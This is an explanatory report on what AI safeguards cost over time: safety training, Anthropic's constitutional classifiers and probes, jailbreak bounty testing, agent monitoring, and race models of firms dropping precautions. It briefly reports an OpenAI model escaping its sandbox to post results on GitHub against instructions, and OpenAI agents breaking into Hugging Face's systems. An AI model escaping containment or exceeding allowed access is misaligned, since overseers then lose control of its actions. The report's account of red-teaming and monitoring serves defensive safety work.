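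The first 500 reviews happen only once, but the weekly checks continue for as long as the service runs. If the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week (an invented figure), the weekly checks would add up to 500 after 25 weeks and keep growing by about 1,000 a year. The number of checks per patient would fall if the number of patients grew while the sample stayed at 20, but it would stay constant if the physician always checked a fixed percentage.

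Checking a small sample takes less work but reveals problems more slowly. If the AI made a serious error in 0.5% of cases, a physician who checked 20 prescriptions a week would find one about every ten weeks. In those ten weeks, the AI would make about 50 such errors if it saw 1,000 patients a week. If Nolla Health replaced the underlying model, the results from the first 500 patients would come from the old one, and the state would have to decide whether to restart the count.

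## Which safeguards on today's AI systems are paid once, and which on every use?

Developers of language models, the AI systems that write text and code, pay for some safeguards before release and for others afterwards. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it. A filter that checks its conversations uses computing power on every query. Developers also have to test and repair their defences again when attackers find a new method or a new model gains a dangerous ability.

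For a company that has released M models, answered Q queries and revised its defences U times, the price of caution is roughly

C = m × M + q × Q + u × U,

where m, q and u are the average costs per model, per query and per revision. The table sorts the main safeguards by the event that triggers their cost.

| Trigger | Safeguards and losses | How the total grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new model | Safety training, removal of dangerous training data, tests before release | With the number of models |
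| A query or a step by an agent | Filters, monitoring, human approvals, wrongly refused requests | With use |
| A new attack or ability | Renewed attack tests, retrained filters, investigations | With the number of surprises |

As with staged rollouts, m × M grows with every model the company releases, although its average per query still falls if each model answers more queries than the last. The query term grows with every query, and the company can slow that growth only by reducing q.

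### Training and testing each model

OpenAI publishes its test results for a new model in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, covers dangerous requests, health advice, deception and obedience to restrictions, among other topics, and includes tests by outside groups. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed 75 days later. At that pace, the company would do this testing about five times a year. It can reuse questions and software from the previous round, but somebody still has to run the tests and interpret the results.

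Training a model to behave well used to take very little computing. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that they trained to follow instructions using human ratings. The main training runs took about 65 petaflop/s-days (a standard unit of computing), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. That ratio is out of date, because developers now use far more computing in the later stages of training. It also leaves out the pay of the people who wrote and ranked the examples.

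### Lost performance

Safety training can also make a model worse at other work. Researchers call any extra cost of making a system aligned an alignment tax, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike counts lost performance as one of three kinds. The developer does the safety training once, but users get the weaker model on every query until a better one replaces it. The lost performance is therefore a recurring cost, like the delivery robot's permanent gap in reward.

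InstructGPT lost some of GPT-3's ability to answer questions about a passage and to translate French into English. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much, but not all, of that ability by mixing ordinary text back into the training.

Models that reason at length before answering have had similar losses. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues took models that had already learned to reason and trained them to refuse harmful requests. The models became safer but less accurate on reasoning problems. Training on short, direct refusals made them safer than training on examples with worked-out reasoning did, but reduced their accuracy more. Another 2025 paper, *SafeChain*, reported that examples with worked-out reasoning improved safety while preserving performance on six reasoning tests. The size of the loss seems to depend a good deal on the training examples, so a measurement from one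 method is weak evidence of how small the loss can be.

### Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes as the company's most capable open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the environments where the model practised by trial and error, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

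Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

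The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than K3 was. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend the limit of what models can do in cyberattacks. The released version scores below DeepSeek's open model, which the uncut version would have outscored.

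Whether the 9.5-point loss is a harm or a benefit depends on who is using the model. Moonshot wants to keep this skill from criminals, but a firm that looks for flaws in its own software also goes without it every time it uses the model. Ordinary programming seems to have suffered little. Constantin reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, which is less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Measuring the loss in ordinary programming properly would require the uncut version's score on the same test.

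Removing the data has no running cost for Moonshot. This is especially useful for an open-weight model, because the company can't filter conversations with copies on other people's computers. It also can't recall those copies, and their new owners may restore some of the missing skill with further training.

### A filter on every conversation

When people can use a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can check each conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for Anthropic's Claude models. The system uses classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, here harmful and harmless. Anthropic mainly wants it to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers that its safety training should prevent.

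The system works as follows:

1. Developers write a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules might permit an explanation of high-school chemistry, for example, and forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals.
2. A language model generates many example conversations on both sides of the line, and software varies them by rewording and translating them.
3. Engineers train two classifiers on these examples.
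4. In use, one classifier checks the user's message. The other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

Developers write rules and train classifiers only occasionally, but the classifiers check every query. This checking increased the computation needed to answer by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

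The developer pays for the computing, while the refusals affect users. If all the extra refusals were of harmless requests, an increase of 0.38 percentage points would mean 3,800 more harmless requests refused per million.

### How two stages made the filter cheaper

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the separate classifiers for the question and the answer with a single one that reads both. Further testing had shown that separate checks could miss harm that was visible only when the two were read together. The single classifier was more reliable but used 50% more computing than the older design.

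They then ran this large classifier only on the roughly 10% of conversations flagged by a smaller one, which screened every conversation using about a third as much compute. The smaller classifier could be oversensitive because a false alarm led to a second check instead of a refusal.

Finally, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a probe. A language model computes many internal numbers, called activations, as it writes. The probe takes a weighted sum of them and turns it into a score for how harmful the conversation looks. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, they calculate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a large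 classifier, and a weighted average of their two scores determines whether the system refuses.

Suppose the large classifier costs one unit per conversation, and 1,000 conversations arrive. The approximate costs are:

- 1,000 units if the large classifier reads everything.
- 433 units with the small classifier in front, which is 333 for the screening and 100 for the second checks.
- 55 units with the probe in front, nearly all of it for the second checks.

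The eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report for the probe is the drop from 433 to 55. A newer, better-optimised large classifier had already brought a threefold reduction by itself.

The probe depends on a particular model's activations, so engineers have to train a new one for each model they protect, while several models can share a separate classifier. The design therefore reduces the work done on each query but adds work for each model.

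### Are the old and new figures comparable?

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to computation, down from 23.7%. It also reports a refusal rate of 0.05%, which it describes as an 87% drop from the original system. The computation comparison is fairly reliable, but the refusal comparison is not.

A filter's percentage cost depends on the model it protects, since the same filter looks cheap next to an expensive model. The 1% figure applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4, while the 2025 tests used the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the filters with each other:

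| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate checks of question and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One large classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

On this scale, the cost fell by a factor of about 29, which is close to the factor of 24 between 23.7% and 1%.

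Refusals fell much less, by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The older figure of 0.38 percentage points was the difference between refusal rates with and without the filter in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is a difference of 19 conversations, which Anthropic found was not statistically significant. The 0.050% is the share of queries the new system flagged during a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It includes any queries that deserved a refusal, so the share wrongly refused may be lower.

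The table also shows that the final design refuses 50 in 100,000 queries, up from 36 in the design before it. Users therefore lost a little of the earlier reduction in refusals when Anthropic made the system cheaper.

### When research pays for itself

Research can permanently reduce a recurring cost. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on answering queries. The 2025 filter would add $23.7 million a year, and the 2026 filter about $1 million. If the research behind the newer filter cost $10 million (an invented figure), the company would recover that in a little over five months. A company that spends only $1 million a year would need 44 years, unless it could copy a published design.

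Even at 1%, the filter takes computing power on every request. If the company's traffic grew 24-fold, the filter would use as much computing power as the old one did before the growth.

### Testing that has to start again

Nobody can prove that a filter will stop every jailbreak, so Anthropic pays people to look for failures. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours testing a prototype of the 2025 system. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on nearly all the forbidden questions. In a public trial the following February, the improved system resisted for five days. By the end of the seventh day, four people had got through every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that 339 of the more successful participants spent about 3,700 hours on the trial, and it paid $55,000 in prizes.

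The new design needed new tests, and Cunningham and colleagues report another 1,736 hours of testing for the final version. The three rounds total more than 8,400 hours, or over four years of full-time work for one person.

In the last round, testers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. Against the older design, they had found 13 in 695,000 attempts. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 weaknesses on average, but testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The results therefore suggest that the new system is safer, but don't establish by how much. The questions and prizes also changed between rounds.

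When a weakness is found, Anthropic's engineers can add a rule to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without starting over. Each revision is probably much cheaper than the original research. But the number of revisions depends on the attackers, who have no reason to stop looking for weaknesses.

Safeguards can also stop being adequate when models gain new abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI had told it to post some results only on the company's messaging system, but the public instructions for the task said to post them on GitHub. Instead of giving up as earlier models had, the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. The existing tests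 had not revealed this behaviour, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests as a way to measure known risks and adds monitoring and adversarial audits, in which testers search for bad behaviour. Some safeguards become compulsory once a model reaches a certain level of ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that Astra was the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity, a rating that required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. That would add safety work for each training run as well as each release.

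### Watching agents at work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running programs and sending messages. Each step can be acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. A monitor for agents therefore has to follow the whole sequence, which can last for days.

OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). This monitoring has four automated layers. Probes read the model's activations, a second model reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigative agent looks into suspicious cases, and a further automated investigation follows. People then respond to the findings. As in Anthropic's filter, checks that use less compute run before those that use more.

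OpenAI estimates that its automated monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored work, about 20 times the figure for Anthropic's new filter. Anthropic's classifiers screen for a narrow range of content about weapons, while OpenAI's monitors have to detect many kinds of misconduct, including some that nobody has seen before. The gap therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's monitoring is inefficient.

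Because OpenAI's rule has a threshold, more of the company's work needs monitoring as more models reach Astra's level. If the monitored share of its computing rose from 20% to 80% while the cost per monitored hour halved, the total cost of monitoring would double, even with no growth in total computing.

More efficient methods may offset some of this. The AI research company Goodfire built probes that detect reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes the probes as efficient enough to run in real time at large scale.

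Monitoring can also take up users' time. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models can pause a session and ask the user to inspect it, which wastes the user's time if the alarm is false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since adjusted it to interrupt less often. In the weeks after restoring access, OpenAI did not see the model get around the safeguards in any serious way.

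### Do experienced users supervise less?

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, supervise it themselves. They can approve each action by hand or let the agent approve actions automatically, and they can interrupt it at any time. If users came to trust the agent with experience until they no longer had to check anything, they would need to do this work only at first.

Anthropic's data from early 2026 show a partial shift in that direction. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. People with 750 or more sessions do so in over 40%. But they also interrupt the agent more often. The personal wiki jc-aiwiki, which summarizes the study, gives an interruption rate of 5% for people with about ten sessions and about 9% for experienced users.

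Experienced users thus seem to replace some approvals with watching and stepping in. Suppose each session involves 50 actions, and users who don't choose automatic approval approve each one by hand. Over 100 sessions, new users would approve 4,000 actions by hand and experienced users fewer than 3,000. That is at least a quarter fewer, but the number of approvals still grows in proportion to use.

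The figures don't prove that experience causes the change. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may give it different tasks. Claude Code also asks for manual approval unless the user changes the settings, so some of the increase may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

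Another way to save users work is to have a machine review actions for them. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that hands the final decision on borderline actions to a separate reviewing agent. The user has fewer actions to approve, but every review uses computing power.

### The cost of staff

Developers publish the computing their safeguards use as a percentage, but they don't publish comparable figures for staff time. Staff have to write the constitution, judge borderline cases, respond to alarms and repair the filters. Without knowing how many hours this takes, nobody outside the companies can calculate the total cost of caution or tell whether cheaper computing has reduced it much.

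Human review could easily become the larger part of the cost. Suppose a service answers 100 million queries a day and flags 0.05% of them, or 50,000. If staff read 2% of the flagged conversations and spend five minutes on each, they need about 83 hours a day, the work of ten people. If traffic doubles and the company keeps reading the same share, it needs twenty people.

Incidents add work that is harder to plan for. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the outside evaluation group METR examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that this was far too much for a small team to read, so the investigators used AI to analyse it and spent roughly $400,000 on computing credits. That sum doesn't include the investigators' own time, some of which they spent working out whether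 they could trust the AI's analysis.

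## How does the timing of the cost change the temptation to drop safeguards?

Developers compete for customers, so money or time one of them spends on safeguards can help a rival that spends less. The pressure to drop safeguards depends partly on when the cost arises. A firm can avoid an up-front cost only by skipping the precaution before launch, but it can stop paying a running cost at any time.

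### Performance, development and delay

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* sorts alignment taxes by what the developer gives up. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing and pay for people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a trained model safe enough to release.

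Leike converts lost performance into extra computing. If a safer model has to answer every question twice and pick the better answer to match the original, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of questions, the tax is 30%, because three of the four are extra. (Leike gives 40%, which counts the first attempt as well.)

Performance taxes recur with every query, but the taxes of development and delay mostly fall before launch. Leike roughly guesses that the development tax on InstructGPT was 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop, and most of that didn't depend on model size. The delay was about nine months at first and fell to about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code. He warns that more capable models will eventually need different methods, so speeding up the present process may not shorten later delays.

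Whether development costs ever end depends on what kind of solution researchers find. In one scenario Leike considers, AI systems do the alignment research, and every new generation of models needs a fixed amount of it. Suppose this work would normally take computing worth 1% of the new model's development cost, but safeguards on the AI doing it add a tax of 1,000%, bringing the total to 11%. A developer could probably afford this, but would have to pay it again for each generation. If the tax were ten times higher for the next generation, the work would cost slightly more than developing the model itself. Leike warns that performance taxes could compound in this way.

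In the second scenario, researchers find a solution that keeps working however capable the models become. Nobody has found one yet, but if someone did, the cost would be one-time, and people would just need to raise enough money before it was too late. If they could raise $100 billion, they could still afford a solution that cost $11 billion instead of $1 billion.

### A three-month delay or 2% forever

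Suppose two firms can each earn 100 a month. One delays its launch by three months for safety tests, which costs it 300 once. The other launches immediately with a filter that takes 2% of its revenue. At 2 a month, the filter would take twelve and a half years to cost 300. If a new model with a different safeguard replaces the product after a year, the filter will have cost 24.

If a firm discounts future money by more than about 8% a year, the filter never becomes more expensive than the delay, because paying 2 a month forever costs less in today's money than paying 300 now. But the delay costs less than 300 if the firm has an older product to sell in the meantime. If that product earns 80 a month, the delay costs only 60, and the filter payments add up to that after 30 months.

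The comparison changes if the first firm to market keeps the customers it wins. The table shows the total loss if the delayed firm never recovers some of its customers.

| Safeguard | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 12.5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay, no lasting loss of customers | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Delay, rival keeps a fifth of the customers | 480 | 1,440 | 3,240 |
| Delay, rival keeps all the customers | 1,200 | 6,000 | 15,000 |
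| 2% running cost, no customers leave | 24 | 120 | 300 |

The delay happens only once, but the loss of customers makes its cost recurring. If both firms wait three months, neither gains on the other and each loses at most 300. Most of the temptation to skip the tests therefore comes from the possibility that the rival will skip them.

It isn't clear how often the first firm keeps its customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists several advantages of being first, such as patents, early access to scarce talent and data, and the difficulty customers have switching. But a later firm can copy research and learn from the leader's mistakes, and some studies have found that entering late is often better. Askell and colleagues say their analysis covers the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

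When customers can switch easily, a delay does less harm because the late firm can win them back, but a running cost does more harm because they can leave just as easily. Leike notes that switching is particularly easy for companies that use models through a programming interface, and thinks even a 10% performance tax might be too much in a competitive market. Suppose our second firm passes its 2% on to customers, and one in 200 of them leaves each month. After a year it has lost about 6% of them, and the monthly loss of revenue is almost three times what the filter costs.

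### One large temptation or many small ones

A firm is most tempted to avoid an up-front cost just before launch, when it has the whole 300 to gain. This temptation is stronger for small firms. A $10 million safety programme takes 1% of revenue at a firm that earns $1 billion, but half at one that earns $20 million. A standard that requires such a programme therefore favours large firms, even if it applies to every firm.

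Once the firm has paid, it can't get the money or the three months back by abandoning the safeguard. It might still have a reason to abandon it if the safeguard also reduces performance, as safety training sometimes does. But if the safeguard has no drawback beyond the initial work, the temptation to drop it ends at launch and returns only with the next model.

A recurring cost gives the firm a smaller reason to drop the safeguard than a one-time cost does, but the firm faces that reason every month. If there is a 1% chance each month that a bad quarter or a new manager leads the firm to switch its filter off, the chance that the filter is still on after 150 months is about 22%.

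A clean record can make a firm more likely to drop a safeguard. A manager might think there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger would cause an incident in 5% of months without the filter. If the filter stops every incident, the record will be clean whether or not the danger is real, so the estimate should stay at 50%. A manager who forgets that the filter was on might treat the quiet months as evidence that the danger doesn't exist, and wrongly lower the estimate to about 23% after two years and 4% after five. The firm can avoid this mistake by counting the attacks the filter blocks, or by testing what would happen without the filter in a closed environment.

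### When rivals can respond

A firm that drops a safeguard may also lose later if its rivals follow. Suppose dropping it saves the firm 2 now, but all its rivals have dropped it by the next period, and from then on the firm is worse off by 1 each period. The loss could come from more frequent accidents or from customers losing trust in the whole industry.

Let δ be the value today of 1 unit in the next period. The later losses add up to

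δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ).

The firm does at least as well by keeping the safeguard if this total is at least 2, which requires δ to be at least two thirds. At a δ of 0.5, the later losses are worth 1, so the firm gains by dropping the safeguard. At 0.9 they are worth 9, so the firm gains by keeping it. If a cheaper safeguard reduced the immediate saving from dropping it to 1, a δ of 0.5 would be enough. Research that makes safeguards cheaper, as Anthropic's did for its filter, can therefore also make an agreement between rivals easier to keep.

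δ depends on both a firm's patience and how likely it thinks the race is to continue. A firm may value next year's money at 95% of today's but see a one-in-three chance that a rival will have won the market by then. Its δ is then about 0.63, just too low to sustain cooperation. Firms that expect the race to end soon have less reason to protect future cooperation.

The calculation assumes that rivals can see the change by the next period. If they take several periods to notice, the firm saves 2 in each period before the losses begin. With a lag of k periods, δ to the power k must be at least two thirds.

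| Periods before rivals respond | Lowest δ at which keeping the safeguard pays |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.97 |

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar effect in a more detailed model of two firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the leading technology gets ahead of safety research. The firms can agree to keep pace with safety research and threaten to race forever if either breaks the agreement. The agreement fails when the danger is low and can hold when it is high enough, however long each firm takes to discover the other's progress. When the danger is moderate, the agreement can hold only if they discover it quickly enough. Greater patience also favours restraint.

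Seeing each other's conduct may not be enough to make both firms stop if they doubt each other's judgment. The argument for mutual stopping in *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), also relies on each firm knowing that the other is rational.

There is some experimental evidence that people follow a rival who drops precautions. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. People were substantially more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also encouraged it. These findings come from exploratory analysis, after the two effects the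 researchers had set out to test did not appear. One was that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The participants also weren't running companies, so the experiment is only weak evidence about what a board of directors would do.

The threat of retaliation works better for running costs than for one-time costs. If a firm skips its three months of tests, a rival that has already finished its own can respond only by skipping the tests on its next model. That threat is weak if models are years apart or the first launch decides the market. If a firm drops a filter, the rival can drop its own the next month. A firm that keeps its filter while others drop theirs also has less to lose, since it can stop paying for the filter once it sees what they have done. So a running cost can make cooperation easier to sustain, even though it tempts firms to drop the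 safeguard every month.

### What race models assume about time

Many formal models omit running costs. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), mainstream models of research and development treat safety testing as a fixed cost or a temporary delay.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, and chooses it only once. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

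A team that lowers s slightly is more likely to win, but it also adds danger in the cases where it would have won anyway. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at

s = μ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, μ is the highest possible capability, and e measures hostility, from 0 for teams that don't care who wins to 1 for teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If hostility falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions.

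In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about capability usually increases the risk. If the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. Such information can show a team that the race is close. Firms in the repeated game need a different kind of information, namely whether others have kept their safeguards. Armstrong's teams couldn't use that information because they choose only once.

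*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models safety as both a running cost and a loss of speed. Safe players incur a cost c in every round and move at speed 1, while unsafe players avoid this cost and move at a higher speed s. Each round brings some revenue, and the winner gets a large prize at the end. An unsafe player has a probability p of suffering a setback and losing everything.

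In a short race, the prize is worth so much more than the revenue that the running cost hardly matters. Two unsafe players finish s times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so both do better by being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s. However, an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between them, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but players tend to become unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps in a short race only in this range.

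In a long race, the revenue from each round and the chance of getting caught matter more than the prize. In an example from Han and colleagues, revenue is 4 per round, safety costs 1 and unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Against a safe rival, a safe player earns 1 per round. An unsafe player earns 2.4 if nobody checks, but an average of 1.2 if inspectors catch it half the time and it loses its earnings for those rounds. A 20% chance of losing everything in a setback reduces the 1.2 to 0.96, which is less than the safe player earns. Players who stay safe until their rival is unsafe can also discourage unsafe behaviour in a long race, especially when inspections are rare. Han and colleagues also found cases in which the risk is low and players are too cautious, so less monitoring would make them better off overall.

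Even a large reduction in the cost of safety may not make a race safer. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, explains Trager and colleagues' model of how firms choose between safety and performance. Suppose a discovery halves the risk at every level of performance, from 10% to 5% for a firm's current system. The firm can keep the safer system, or it can build a more powerful one that brings the risk back to 10%. Competition pushes it to build the more powerful system, which can cancel the whole safety benefit. The discovery does reduce risk if the firm is already so close to the highest achievable performance that going further would be too expensive. The basic model doesn't include changes over time, so it can't show whether a firm would later drop a safeguard already in use.

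*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines delay over a longer period, from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human experts in every field. Three competing companies each choose a constant share of their computing for research. They get through this period in 18 months, whereas a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months. A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. The calculation assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so its figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict the actual risk.

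### Can caution pay for itself?

These models mostly assume that safety reduces a firm's revenue. But if the 2% filter brings in more than 2 a month in extra sales, the firm has a reason to keep it whatever its rivals do. Leike reports that raters preferred answers from a small version of InstructGPT to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Training the model to follow instructions made it more useful as well as better aligned. That comparison doesn't cover safeguards that refuse some requests, and those may put customers off.

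Business customers may pay more for a safer model because they bear some of the cost when it fails. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that this lets the provider charge a higher access fee, and that competition between these customers generally leads to more investment in safety. Competition between model developers can have the opposite effect.

Askell and colleagues accept that sales, reputation and liability give firms reasons to be careful. They suggest that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure make unsafe products expensive. These pressures may be weaker for AI, since customers can rarely judge how safe a model is and many of the people it could harm aren't customers. A disaster could also cost more than the company can pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that firms have less incentive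 to prevent harms that are delayed or hard to trace.

Even so, firms that would all prefer a safer industry can sometimes get one by agreeing to cooperate. Askell and colleagues identify five things that make this more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large benefit if everyone does, a small loss for a firm that cooperates alone, a small gain from cheating, and a bad outcome if everyone cheats.

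Suppose a firm gets 10 if both it and its rival are careful, 4 if it is careful alone, 8 if it cheats alone and 6 if both cheat. Being careful is the better choice if the firm thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. If a firm that is careful alone gets 5 instead of 4, a likelihood above one third is enough. Askell and colleagues also point out that cooperation is generally easier when firms meet repeatedly, because they can build trust and fear retaliation. Very rapid progress would reduce that advantage by making the race more like a single round.

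### Which remedy fits which cost?

Shared research suits one-time costs because one firm can find a method and the rest can use it. If five firms split a $10 million project, each pays $2 million, and the saving matters most to the smallest firm. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows that sharing can also be part of a bargain. The leader in a race gives a rival some of its discoveries, and the rival agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. In some cases, both have reason to keep the bargain without outside enforcement.

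A public subsidy can do the same for a firm that can't afford the initial work, but its effect depends on its design. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines whether cheaper computing makes developers' systems safer. The answer depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing. Giving the subsidy only to safety-conscious developers isn't reliably better, especially if they are only slightly more careful than their competitors. A subsidy that pays for specific tests may be safer than one a firm can spend on anything, though it could still free up money for faster development.

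Neither sharing nor a subsidy fully solves the problem of delay, because money doesn't bring back customers who have joined a rival. A common waiting period helps more, since no firm can then gain by launching early. The regulator only has to check once per model that the tests are complete, and it can block the launch if they aren't.

Safeguards that run continuously need repeated inspection, because a firm that passes at launch can switch its filter off the next day. If switching it off saves 2 a month and inspectors have a 5% chance of noticing in any month, the fine has to be at least 40 to remove the gain. If the chance is 1%, the fine has to be at least 200. Inspections add another recurring cost, although research that makes the safeguard cheaper also reduces the fine needed.

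The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a long-running industry body, inspects nuclear power plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues note that observers generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemicals industry. One possible reason is its agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and report on models before release, which would shorten how long a firm could cheat unnoticed.

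Inspectors also have to check how fast each company does its research, because that speed creates the temptation to drop safeguards. In Gan's model, audits of safety work don't slow the race if each company can still choose its own speed. Even requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing for safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% under the common limit on research.

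## What have developers done with safeguards under competition?

If race models are right, competition should push firms hardest to drop safeguards that delay a launch, and should gradually weaken ongoing ones. Testing this against real cases requires a record of what a company did and why. Accident investigators produced one for Uber, while OpenAI and Anthropic have published safety policies that describe how they may respond to rivals.

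### Uber's second operator

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined both the crash and how Uber ran its tests.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber originally put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The other sat beside them with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It said this would let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for one person to do both jobs.

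A second operator in each car is a recurring cost because the company pays an extra hour of wages for every hour of driving. With one operator per car instead of two, the 254 operators in Tempe could cover twice as many hours on the road.

Uber seems to have thought of the second operator mainly as a note-taker, but a second person can also notice danger. That night, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. A colleague in the next seat might have seen the pedestrian, or at least discouraged the operator from watching the show.

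Checking on operators is also recurring work, and Uber did little of it. Its cars already had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually after someone had reported a possible infraction. The operator in the fatal 2018 crash had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB calls her inattention a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people watch a machine less carefully than they should.

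### Uber's emergency braking

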